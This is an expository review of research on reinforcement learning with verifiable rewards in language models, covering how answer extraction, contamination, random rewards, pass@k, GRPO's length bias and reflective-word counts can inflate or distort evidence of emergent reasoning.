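A benchmark program also has to find the final answer in the model's text, and the rule it uses can create a gain in score. Suppose the correct answer is 18 and a model ends its solution with "She needs 18 eggs for the 3 cakes". A program that takes the last number reads 3 and marks the answer wrong. A program that looks for an answer between tags finds nothing. A program that accepts the right number anywhere in the text marks the answer correct, but would do the same if 18 had appeared only in a discarded calculation.

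Suppose the base model solves 60% of the problems but uses the required tags in only 40% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. The strict program, which accepts only tagged answers, gives it 24%. If training teaches it nothing except to use the tags every time, its score rises to 60%. The reward in zero-RL usually depends on the same kind of program, so we would expect tag use to be among the first things a model learns. We could detect the problem with little effort by scoring both models' saved answers under several rules and reading the answers on which the rules disagree.

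A score can also rise because the model leaves fewer questions unanswered. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested models on factual questions. DeepSeek-V3 gave no usable answer to 480 of them, compared with 81 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 was also more accurate on the questions both models attempted, at 34.6% compared with 27.5%, so its improvement did not come only from answering more questions. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's text cut the unanswered questions from 2,492 to 76, but accuracy on the questions attempted both before and after fine-tuning only went from 17.4% to 17.5%. Anyone who counted unanswered questions as wrong could have mistaken the Qwen model's additional guesses for greater knowledge.

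Tu and colleagues argue that developers often overstate gains from RLVR, partly because their evaluation settings differ. They re-evaluated published models under common settings, averaging scores over 32 answers per question. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model from Nvidia, the published score was 8.7 points higher than the re-evaluated score on Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, but 6.4 points lower on AMC 2023, a maths competition. Across the six benchmarks, the differences almost cancelled out, so this model's individual scores were unreliable but not inflated overall.

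### Problems the model has seen before

Benchmark problems and their solutions circulate on the web, so they can end up in pretraining data, which researchers call contamination. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for it by giving models the first part of a problem and asking them to continue. One MATH-500 problem is "For how many positive integers n > 1 is 2²⁴ a perfect nth power?" Given only the part before "2²⁴", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question word for word and then correctly answered 7. Llama-3.1-8B instead wrote a different question about divisors.

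The table gives results when the models saw the first 60% of each problem:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the problem exactly | Llama-3.1-8B completed it exactly |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025 version) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen2.5 came out in 2024, before the last two sets of problems. The model also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench. This difference is hard to explain without memorisation.

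Contamination raises the base model's score, but it can also inflate the gain from training if the base model recalls an answer only some of the time. Training on right answers can then make the recall more reliable, and the score will rise just as it would if the model had learned to work the problem out. However, a model that can complete a problem's text hasn't necessarily memorised the solution, and a model can reason about a problem it has seen before. The practical remedy is to use problems written after the base model's data was collected. AIME 2025 serves this purpose for Qwen2.5, but not for base models from 2026.

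Wu and colleagues built a test that can't leak. Their program generates arithmetic expressions with between 1 and 20 steps from random whole numbers, fractions, squares and cubes. The answers are often long decimals that a model will almost never match exactly, so the researchers gave partial credit during training:

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| ÷ (|b| + ε), 1)

Here a is the model's answer, b is the correct one, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 200 and the model gives 200.4, the reward is 1 − 0.2 − 0.001 = 0.799. Trained with this reward on 700 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily on 300 others and eventually exceeded the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Contamination therefore can't explain all of Qwen's gains from reinforcement learning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been instruction-tuned,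 did not exceed its own best of 16.

### Gains from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reported that Qwen models improved on standard maths benchmarks even when the reward had nothing to do with whether the answer was right. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on MATH-500. They rewarded each answer at random with probability one half, and in a separate run rewarded answers that matched a common wrong answer. Both rewards noticeably raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained little or got worse.

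The template again explains part of the gain. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started from a low score with its chat template, and much of the apparent gain only brought it back to what it could do without one. Wu and colleagues attribute the rest to how GRPO limits updates. An update gains nothing by moving a token's probability beyond set limits, for example 20% above or below its old value. Within those limits, random rewards push the probability up as often as down, and the pushes cancel out. Outside them, only pushes back toward the old value have an effect.

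For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the two corrections balance. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so the token never reaches the upper limit and only the upward correction applies. Over many updates, tokens the model already strongly favoured become even more likely, including those that make up any answer it has memorised.

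On the generated arithmetic, random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones quickly ruined the model. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not Qwen's strength in maths, explains the gains on MATH-500, but their evidence does not establish this. Long arithmetic differs from competition maths in many ways besides being new to the model, and the quirk in GRPO would strengthen any behaviour the model already tended to produce, memorised or not. Shao and colleagues had proposed reasoning in code as one such behaviour. A test on new competition problems of the same type and difficulty as MATH-500 would better distinguish between these explanations.

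Whichever explanation is right, the experiment shows that a rising score on a familiar benchmark doesn't establish that the model learned from the correctness of its answers, let alone that reasoning emerged. Researchers can use a control run with random rewards to measure how much of the gain occurs even when rewards don't depend on correctness.

### Training on the test questions

Developers normally keep test questions out of training so that a good score reflects more than memorised answers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, asked how much this separation matters for reinforcement learning. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training questions and another directly on its test questions, and then gave both the test. Their measure, the Oracle Performance Gap, is

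(score after training on the test set − score after training on the training set) ÷ score after training on the test set

A large gap means that seeing the test questions in advance helps a great deal. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the gap was almost zero:

| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | Trained on training questions | Trained on test questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% | −0.05% |
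| GSM8K | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% | 0.16% |

Training on a tenth of the MATH training set was enough for the model to score 73.6%. By contrast, it scored 42.0% when Chen and colleagues fine-tuned it on written solutions to the MATH training questions, and 64.2% when they fine-tuned it on the test questions. Both scores are below the 68.8% it scored with no further training, so this kind of fine-tuning was a poor baseline.

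Chen and colleagues take the near-zero gap as a sign that these benchmarks are too weak to measure generalisation, but the way GRPO works could also explain it. The model learns nothing from questions it always gets wrong, so training on the test set can't teach it to answer them. If reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it can sometimes solve, and that reliability carries over to other problems, we would expect a near-zero gap even on a good benchmark.

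Their breakdown by difficulty is more useful because it shows differences that the average scores hide. They trained five models, each on one difficulty level of MATH, and tested all of them on every level. The models' average scores were all between 78.6% and 80.1%. But the model trained on the level being tested beat the average of the others by 2.6 points on level 1 problems and by 9.1 points on level 5 problems.

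They also trained models on 2,000 similar problems and tested them on five groups of increasingly different problems. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.25 points on the most similar group and lost 2.5 points on the least similar. Each group had only 80 problems, so that loss amounts to two problems and could easily be due to chance. The decline across all five groups is better evidence that the gains were partly specific to the training problems.

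### Jumps that the metric creates

A score can also make steady improvement look like a sudden breakthrough. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, each must be right, and the model gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others. Its chance of solving the problem is that probability multiplied by itself ten times:

| Accuracy on each step | Accuracy on the whole problem |
|---|---|
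| 0.60 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

If accuracy per step rises evenly from 0.60 to 0.99 over a training run, the benchmark score stays near zero for a while and then rises sharply. Someone looking only at the score might conclude that the model suddenly learned to reason halfway through. Schaeffer and colleagues made this argument in 2023 about abilities that seemed to appear abruptly in larger language models. Many of the jumps disappeared when they scored the outputs with partial credit.

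The jump in solved problems is still real, and it matters to anyone who wants the problems solved, but it isn't evidence of a sudden change inside the model. To look for such a change, researchers need to measure performance on the individual steps at the same checkpoints.

Accuracy can't establish that a model has learned to correct itself. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves 11% of problems that require ten correct steps. If it learned to catch and repair half of its mistakes, it would end up with 90% of steps right and solve 35% of the problems. It would also solve 35% if it never checked its work but made half as many mistakes.

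### Allowing many attempts

So far, accuracy has meant the chance that one answer is right. To find out whether a model can solve a problem at all, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. The formula is the same as for a search for examples, with p now the model's success rate:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 2% of the time has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@256 of 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or 99.4%. Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers usually sample n answers, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k would include at least one of them:

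pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. If 2 of 10 answers are right, pass@5 is 1 − C(8, 5) ÷ C(10, 5) = 1 − 56 ÷ 252 = 0.78. Using the observed success rate of 0.2 instead gives 1 − (1 − 0.2)^5 = 0.67. That shortcut is too low on average, while the calculation with C(n, k) is right on average. The benchmark's pass@k is the mean over its problems.

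Which of two models scores higher can depend on k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. On a set of 100 problems, a base model might solve each of 90 problems in 5% of attempts and never solve the other 10, while the trained model solves each of 70 problems in 90% of attempts and never solves the other 30. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 63 problems on average and the base model solves 4.5. With enough attempts, the base model will almost certainly solve 90 and the trained model 70.

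| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 63% |
| 16 | 50% | 70% |
| 32 | 73% | 70% |
| 256 | 90% | 70% |

Most people would prefer to use the trained model, even though it can solve fewer of the problems than the base model. A fair comparison gives both models the same number of attempts. Tu and colleagues complain that papers often give the trained model many attempts and the base model only one or five.

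### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by RLVR across several model families, sizes from 7 to 72 billion parameters, several algorithms, and tasks in maths, programming and visual reasoning. Throughout their experiments, the trained models did better on one attempt, but the base models caught up and often overtook them as k, the number of attempts per problem, grew. The base models could solve many problems that the trained models could not, while the reverse was rare.

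Most of the improvement came from problems that the base model already solved occasionally and the trained model solved at least 90% of the time. In one training run, pass@1 rose while pass@256 did not. The base models also assigned high probabilities to the trained models' answers. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR mainly makes a model better at finding answers it could already produce, an effect researchers often call sharpening.

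Models fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning still scored higher than their base models at large k, so pass@k can detect new abilities when a model has them.

Lucky guesses are a more serious worry. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, and 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including at least one right answer. A model that can narrow the answer down to 50 candidates would almost certainly be right at least once. Yue and colleagues tried to rule this out by checking some of the AIME solutions by hand and by including programming tasks, where a solution had to pass every test.

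In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) thought guessing was still a large part of the explanation. They introduced CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as successful only if both the final answer and the written reasoning are correct. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model checked the reasoning in each attempt several times.

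On ordinary pass@k, the base model Qwen2.5-32B quickly caught up with the DAPO model trained from it, as in the earlier study. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which can't have been in Qwen2.5's training data. It was much smaller on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the base model could solve most problems properly given enough attempts, and there was no improvement on Minerva.

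Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward based only on the final answer could improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning reaches the right answer 90% of the time and unsound reasoning 10% of the time. Training will then reward sound reasoning far more often than unsound reasoning. The argument depends on the base model already producing some sound reasoning. It also implies slower progress on problems whose answers are easy to guess.

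The result depends on the AI judge. With 1,024 attempts, even a small rate of wrongly accepted traces could give a model credit for a problem it never solved properly, and wrongly rejected traces could hide problems the base model did solve. Wen and colleagues reduced these risks by comparing lenient and strict ways of combining the judge's verdicts and by reading cases where the base model had a few right answers but no accepted trace. They agreed with the judge's rejections. But the judge was trained on a reasoning model's text, so it may accept traces in the trained model's style more readily. Each AIME also has only 30 problems. Even a perfect judge would establish only that a trace is correct, not that the model relied on it.

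By the rule of three, 1,024 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.3%. A base model that finds a sound solution once in 10,000 attempts would have only about a 10% chance of finding one in 1,024. The trained model's lead therefore shows that sound solutions to some problems were rare before training, but not that they were impossible.

Wen and colleagues found gains on ordinary pass@k in programming, where tests make guessing difficult. At large k, AceReason-Nemotron-7B beat the model it started from on most versions of LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. This is evidence that reinforcement learning can extend what a model solves, but it is weaker evidence about zero-RL because the starting model had already been fine-tuned on text from DeepSeek-R1.

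### Discovery, then sharpening

Both sides may be right about different parts of a training run. Tang and colleagues found that during the early training of their trillion-parameter Ring-Zero model, pass@1024 rose at first and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They call the first phase "discovery" and the second "sharpening". A study that looked only at the later checkpoints would find no expansion.

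The early rise may have come from the model learning to put its answer in tags and stop, because until it did so, even a good solution could fail. Rescoring the base model's answers with a more lenient rule would show how much of the discovery was about format. Tang and colleagues describe the abilities as dormant in the base model and call its pretrained knowledge a "rigid upper bound", so their view is closer to that of Yue and colleagues than the word "discovery" suggests.

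Chess allows a closer look, because a program can list every legal move and the model's probability for each. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained small language models on records of human games, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then applied reinforcement learning to chess puzzles. The model earned a reward only if it played every move of the solution correctly. To estimate the probabilities, they sampled 128 reasoning traces for each puzzle. They then looked for three kinds of change:

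| Change | What happened to the correct move |
|---|---|
| Amplification of a correct move | It was already among the model's top three and became more likely |
| Discovery in the tail | It had a probability below 5% and entered the top three |
| Amplification of a wrong move | It stayed outside the top three while the model's preferred wrong move became more likely |

Training mostly amplified correct moves on easy puzzles. On harder puzzles, it led to discoveries more often, but it also amplified wrong moves more often. This helps explain why averages had been so hard to interpret. Pass@1 rose throughout, but in the larger models pass@16 stayed nearly flat or fell slightly, as we would expect if discoveries on some puzzles offset losses on others.

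A 5% threshold is a lenient standard for calling a move a discovery. A model that plays the right move 3% of the time has a 95% chance of playing it at least once in 100 attempts, so making that single move more likely is still sharpening in the sense used by Yue and colleagues. The distinction between sharpening and discovery is less clear for a whole solution. If a puzzle requires three correct moves and the model finds each 3% of the time, it plays all three about once in 37,000 attempts. If training makes each move likely, the model produces a complete solution that no practical amount of sampling would have found before, even though it already played each move occasionally.

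These models were tiny by current standards, reasoned in chess moves rather than words, and had been fine-tuned before reinforcement learning. The study shows that one training run can have all three effects, but not how common each effect is in large models that solve maths problems.

### Where the dispute stands in late 2026

For zero-RL on maths, most of the evidence still suggests that training mainly makes existing solutions more likely. The October 2026 experiments by Wang and colleagues support this, because a fixed two-token opening recovered most of the gain in accuracy without any further training. They also traced the effect to the training data. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout OLMo-3's mid-training data and retrained the model. When its answers started with "Chicken", the retrained model scored 37.2% on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the original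 data. The model had learned from worked examples what kind of text follows a particular opening.

This evidence covers two model families, whose reinforcement learning runs may have been too short or too easy to require anything new. OLMo-3's mid-training data also included reasoning traces. The results on AIME 2025 and on programming problems suggest that reinforcement learning can sometimes extend what a model can solve, contrary to the strong claim that it never does. The reported expansions tend to come from hard problems that the base model rarely solves. Tu and colleagues also cite work in which unusually long training led to solutions that researchers could not obtain by sampling the base model.

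Part of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as a "new" ability. Suppose a base model would solve a problem once in a million attempts and the trained model solves it half the time. A theorist can describe this as a solution that was always there, while a user can describe it as something the model couldn't do before. Because the measurements fit both descriptions, a paper that claims a new ability should state how many attempts the base model got, with which prompt, and whether anyone checked the working.

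## Response length and reflective words as signs of reasoning

Accuracy and pass@k depend only on final answers, so they can't show whether a model has learned to check its work. Response length and counts of reflective words describe the trace itself, and a program can calculate both at every checkpoint. DeepSeek offered both as evidence of emergent reasoning, but either can rise without any improvement in reasoning because of how researchers set up the training or how they count.

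### GRPO's length bias

GRPO gives each answer a score relative to the rest of its group, called its advantage. In the usual version of the algorithm, the training program divides each answer's contribution by the number of tokens in it. In their March 2025 paper on R1-Zero-like training, Liu and colleagues pointed out that this makes the penalty per token for a wrong answer depend on the answer's length. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 incurs a penalty of 0.01 per token if it is 100 tokens long, but only 0.001 per token if it is 1,000 tokens long. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, and the model's wrong answers tend to get longer. Among right answers, training favors short ones, because they get a bigger boost per token.

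Their correction, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), divides every answer by the same constant, such as the maximum length allowed. With a constant of 1,000, the two versions compare as follows:

| Answer | Length in tokens | Push per token under GRPO | Push per token under Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, advantage −1 | 100 | −0.01 | −0.001 |
| Wrong, advantage −1 | 1,000 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
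| Right, advantage +1 | 100 | +0.01 | +0.001 |
| Right, advantage +1 | 1,000 | +0.001 | +0.001 |

Dr. GRPO also stops dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, because this gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. For example, if one answer in eight is right, that answer's advantage is 0.875 instead of 2.65. The table omits this second change.

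Switching from GRPO to PPO, the older standard alternative, doesn't necessarily remove the length bias. PPO's formula contains no division by length, but Liu and colleagues examined five popular implementations and found the division in all five. These included the code behind SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero, two of the best-known replications of DeepSeek's work.

To see how much the bias matters, the team trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Responses grew longer as the reward rose under both methods, but they kept growing after the reward began to level off only under GRPO. On the benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers and was about as accurate. So the bias caused only part of the growth in this run. In a Llama model with extra maths pretraining, GRPO increased both accuracy and response length, which looks like long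 reasoning emerging. Liu and colleagues warn that the bias may account for the longer responses there too.

It is harder to say how much the bias contributed to DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The formula printed in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each answer as a single unit and doesn't divide by its length, although the training program may have done so. The lengths themselves offer another clue. Liu and colleagues ran both DeepSeek-V3-Base and DeepSeek-R1-Zero on 500 MATH questions and measured the average length of their answers in characters:

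| Type of answer | DeepSeek-V3-Base | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 times |
| Incorrect | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 times |
| Not in the required format | 881 | 7,870 | 8.9 times |

Right and wrong answers grew in length by almost the same factor, which is some evidence that most of the growth had a cause other than the bias. If the bias had been the main cause, we would expect wrong answers to have grown much more. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the trained model also solves harder questions, which need longer answers, and a habit of writing at length could spread from wrong answers to right ones.

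A higher token limit also contributed to the increase in length. DeepSeek limited responses to 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and to 65,536 tokens from then on. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that both accuracy and length jumped at that step as a result. Part of such a jump requires no change in the model. Suppose one response in ten was hitting the old limit, and those responses average 50,000 tokens under the new one. The overall average immediately rises by about 1,700 tokens. The same paper describes the increase in thinking time as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications", which is hard to reconcile with its account of step 8,200.

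### A fall and a surge on a number puzzle

In several early replications, response length fell and then surged, and people took the surge for the aha moment. In a February 2025 pilot study from Sea AI Lab, Liu and colleagues looked for a simpler explanation. They used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player uses arithmetic to combine three or four numbers into a target. With 3, 7 and 25 and a target of 46, the model might try 25 + 7 + 3 = 35, then 25 × 3 − 7 = 68, and then 25 + 7 × 3 = 46. Every failed try adds text, so a model that tries more combinations writes longer answers.

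A right answer earned a reward of 1, a wrong answer in the required format earned 0.1, and a response from which the program couldn't extract an answer earned nothing. Until step 88, the model was mostly learning to earn the 0.1, which it could do most easily by stopping before the token limit and putting something between the answer tags. Long, rambling responses therefore became rarer, and the average length dropped sharply. From step 88 on, the model increasingly earned the full reward by trying more combinations, and its correct answers got longer. It also made more unsuccessful retries, which added to the surge in average length.

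Average length can fall like this even if most responses stay the same. Suppose 40 responses in 100 run to a limit of 1,000 tokens and the other 60 stop after 300. The average is 580 tokens. If training shortens those 40 to 300 tokens as well, the average drops to 300.

So the fall in length came from format, but the rise at least partly reflected useful problem solving. Trying more combinations is a sensible way to solve Countdown, and Liu and colleagues concluded that training turns ineffective retries into effective ones. They rejected only the idea that retrying first appeared with the surge, because base models already did it. Some of the surge may also have come from GRPO's length bias, which the same team described six weeks later.

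They found a weaker connection between response length and reflective words on maths problems. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 8,000 problems from MATH, length fell for about 1,700 updates and then rose, but the number of reflective words did not fall or rise with it. This is weak evidence, because the run was unfinished when they published and had covered the equivalent of only 48 of SimpleRL-Zero's training steps. But it suggests that length can't be used to measure reflection, and that researchers have to look for reflection directly.

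### Reflective words before reinforcement learning

Most of the pilot was about base models. The team took 500 questions from MATH's training set, spread evenly over the five difficulty levels. For each model they sampled eight answers to every question at each of ten temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0, which makes 40,000 responses. They tried the prompt templates of DeepSeek-R1-Zero and SimpleRL-Zero on each model and kept the one it followed better. Then they listed phrases in the responses that suggested a second look, and people verified them:

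| Base models | Examples of reflective phrases |
|---|---|
| Three Qwen2.5 models | "rethink", "recheck", "try again" |
| Microsoft's Rho-Math-7B | "recheck", "re-evaluate", "check again", "try again" |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | "let's try again", "let's think again" |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None |

Reflective phrases tended to be more common at higher sampling temperatures. The Qwen2.5 models produced them most often, and most open replications of DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from Qwen2.5. The teams running those replications were therefore likely to find reflective passages in their trained models regardless of what the training did.

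In the pilot, Liu and colleagues also argued that base models are prone to superficial self-reflection, their term for rechecking that makes a correct answer wrong or doesn't improve the response. Their evidence was that most of the reflective words Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B wrote appeared in incorrect responses.

That argument needs to account for the share of all responses that were wrong. In their March paper, Liu and colleagues report that the model solved only 33% of MATH-500 with the same template. If it also solved about a third of the pilot's questions, about two thirds of its responses were wrong, and we would expect those to contain about two thirds of the reflective words even if reflection were unrelated to accuracy. It would be better to compare the number of reflective words per response, or per thousand tokens, in right and wrong answers to the same question.

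### DeepSeek-V3-Base

The pilot left out the most important base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which DeepSeek had trained to make DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In March, Liu and colleagues tested the base model on 500 MATH questions with DeepSeek's template and found that it already produced "a decent amount of self-reflections".

A response counted as containing self-reflection only if two methods both flagged it. A program searched for fifteen phrases, and GPT-4o-mini read each response and judged whether it contained self-reflection. Each method made mistakes that the other could catch. The program flagged an answer that described trying values of k one after another and told the reader to "increase k and check again", which is an instruction rather than a second thought. GPT-4o-mini flagged an ordinary search in which the model went through the multiples of 4 below 500, rejected 496 because it is not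 a multiple of 3, and settled on 492 without reconsidering anything.

The team counted the questions for which at least one of eight responses contained self-reflection. This makes the behaviour look more common than it is. If 5% of responses contain self-reflection and the responses are independent, 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%, of questions will qualify. The count can show that DeepSeek-V3-Base reflects, but it doesn't measure the share of responses that contain self-reflection.

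The printed examples differ in whether the model reconsiders its work. In a question about Pascal's triangle, the base model narrated an "awkward silence", wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again", and then gave a correct formula for the number of entries in the first n rows. In another response, it wrote "Aha!" and applied a trigonometric identity without revisiting any earlier work. A search for the word "aha" would have counted the second response and missed the first.

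These results refute the claim that self-reflection was absent before DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. They fit DeepSeek's later admission that the base model had been trained on a good deal of reasoning text. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero did reflect more often than the base model on the same questions, so reinforcement learning may well have strengthened the behaviour.

### DeepSeek's ten words

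DeepSeek's own evidence on this point was a word count. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* kept the extract from January but also described the "aha moment" as "a sudden increase in the use of the word 'wait' during reflections". This claim is better because other researchers can test it, but it is also a different claim, since it concerns how often the model used a word. It does not show whether the model's second attempts succeeded.

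DeepSeek also counted a larger group of ten words. Kou and colleagues, who applied the same measure to other models, list them as "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". In DeepSeek's run, "wait" and similar words came to appear several times more often, but Kou and colleagues note that DeepSeek's figures are raw counts, not adjusted for the amount of text.

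Longer responses contain more reflective words even if the model uses them at the same rate. A model that writes "but" five times per thousand tokens will write it five times in a 1,000-token response and forty times in an 8,000-token one. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers to MATH questions were about eight times as long as the base model's, so raw counts could have risen about eightfold without any change in the model's choice of words. A severalfold rise in the raw count therefore doesn't show whether the rate per thousand tokens rose, fell or stayed the same.

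A raw count of reflective words can show that a model checks its work more often per answer, such as four times instead of once. But unless these words have also become more frequent relative to response length, their count adds little to the length curve, and presenting the two together makes them look like separate pieces of evidence.

The sudden increase in "wait" is more interesting, because gradual growth in length wouldn't produce it. The main text does not give the step at which it happened. If it was near step 8,200, the higher token limit could have contributed, because long responses that the old limit had cut off could now continue, with more chances to write "wait". Measuring the rate of "wait" per thousand tokens on a fixed set of questions, under a constant limit, would settle whether it did.

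### How the word list shapes the result

Researchers have made very different choices about which words to count as reflective. DeepSeek included "but" and "however", which often introduce a second thought but are also common in plain exposition, as in "x = −2 is a root, but x must be positive". The Sea AI Lab pilot counted "try again" but excluded "wait" as unreliable. A month later, much the same team excluded "try again" as well.

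Kou and colleagues applied three of these measures to the same OLMo-3 zero-RL run:

| What they counted | Base model | Final checkpoint | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's ten words | 13.7 | 25.8 | 1.9 times |
| "Wait" alone | 4.9 | 12.4 | 2.5 times |
| Seven words from SimpleRL-Zoo, a follow-up to SimpleRL-Zero | 15.1 | 84.0 | 5.6 times |

Depending on the measure, reflective language in this run less than doubled or grew more than fivefold. Kou and colleagues report all three measures per thousand tokens. This is hard to believe for the last measure, because seven words would then make up about one token in twelve. The figures look more like counts per response, in which case longer responses explain part of the increase.

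A word list can also make a model look entirely unreflective if it omits the words that model uses. In Kou and colleagues' own runs on Qwen2.5-Math, the final models never wrote "wait" but did begin sentences with "however", which made up at least 99.6% of the reflective openers the researchers searched for. Counting "wait" would give zero for these models, although DeepSeek's list would capture their use of "however". OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, which Nvidia fine-tuned on text from a later version of DeepSeek-R1, likewise began sentences with "but" and "perhaps" far more often than it wrote "wait".

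Liu and colleagues found no reflective phrases in the outputs of Llama-3.1-8B in their pilot, but in March they reported that Llama models often used the phrase "think again". They don't explain the difference. People checked the phrases in the pilot and may have rejected some that a program would have accepted, whereas the March figures appear to be raw matches.

There is probably no correct list of reflective words. Models pretrained on different data phrase things differently, so a list drawn from one model family will tend to miss reflection in another. Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing the list before they look at the trained model, and by reporting each word separately so that readers can see when a total has doubled because "but" has become more common while "recheck" and "verify" have not.

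### Where models get "wait"

The October 2026 study by Kou and colleagues avoided the choice of list by following one word, "wait", through models' training histories to find out when it entered. The answer depended much more on the training data than on reinforcement learning:

| How developers trained the model | Models that write "wait" | Median uses per thousand tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-RL from a base model without the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
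| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, from a base model without it | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Further training of a base model that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

Accuracy rose sharply in the 18 zero-RL runs, so the word's absence from 17 of them did not mean that training had failed.

Models built on the same base make the clearest comparison. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B and one of DeepSeek's models both started from Qwen2.5-32B. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B scored 91.4% on MATH-500 and hardly ever wrote "wait". DeepSeek's model, which was fine-tuned on text from DeepSeek-R1, scored 89.5% and wrote "wait" 3.25 times per thousand tokens, nearly 2,000 times as often. Judged by reflective language alone, they would seem to be completely different kinds of model, although they solve about the same share of problems.

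Kou and colleagues counted a released model only if it reached at least half of its published accuracy in their tests and hit the length limit in fewer than 20% of its responses. Otherwise, a model might have failed to write "wait" because they were running it badly. They added this rule after seeing some poor scores, which could have introduced bias, but without the rule the word would have been absent in 22 of 23 runs. The threshold for absence also made little difference. With a stricter limit of 0.02 uses per thousand tokens instead of 0.05, the word still counted as absent in 15 of 17 runs.

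The exception, General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B, doesn't seem to be an artefact of sampling. It mostly used "wait" to begin a self-correction, such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here", and it kept using the word when the researchers changed the random seed and the temperature. But the larger Qwen3-14B, trained with the same recipe, used the word 0.04 times per thousand tokens, just below the threshold. This fits the researchers' suspicion that something in the smaller base model caused the difference, though one pair of runs can't confirm it.

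Two reasonable reinforcement learning recipes can change the frequency of "wait" in opposite directions, even when they start from the same base model. OLMo-3's base model already wrote the word, and zero-RL made it much more common. Kou and colleagues trained the same base model for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO, which had no penalty for drifting from the reference model. The rate of "wait" fell to 0.81 times the base model's, while in the developers' run it had risen to 1.58 times by the same step. With a small penalty, the rate stayed about level.

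The size of the increase also depends on the sampling temperature. At a temperature of 1.0, the final OLMo-3 checkpoint wrote "wait" about two and a half times as often as the base model. At 0.6, it wrote the word 76.5 times per thousand tokens, 15 times the base model's rate, and 29% of its responses reached the length limit. Many of those responses may have been stuck in repetition, which is more common at low temperatures.

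Whether a paper reports more or fewer reflective words after training can depend on whether it counts responses that hit the length limit, a detail most readers would overlook. Kou and colleagues compared DeepScaleR, a small model trained further by reinforcement learning, with its starting model. Across all responses, the rate of "wait" fell from 5.04 to 4.15. Among finished responses, it rose from 3.65 to 4.07. The starting model's unfinished responses must have used the word more often than its finished ones.

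The study's provenance results track a word, so by themselves they support only a claim about vocabulary, not about reflection. In a small audit, people judged only about half of the sampled uses after OLMo-3's mid-training to be reflective. Kou and colleagues' separate test with planted errors goes further, because it measures what prompts the word.

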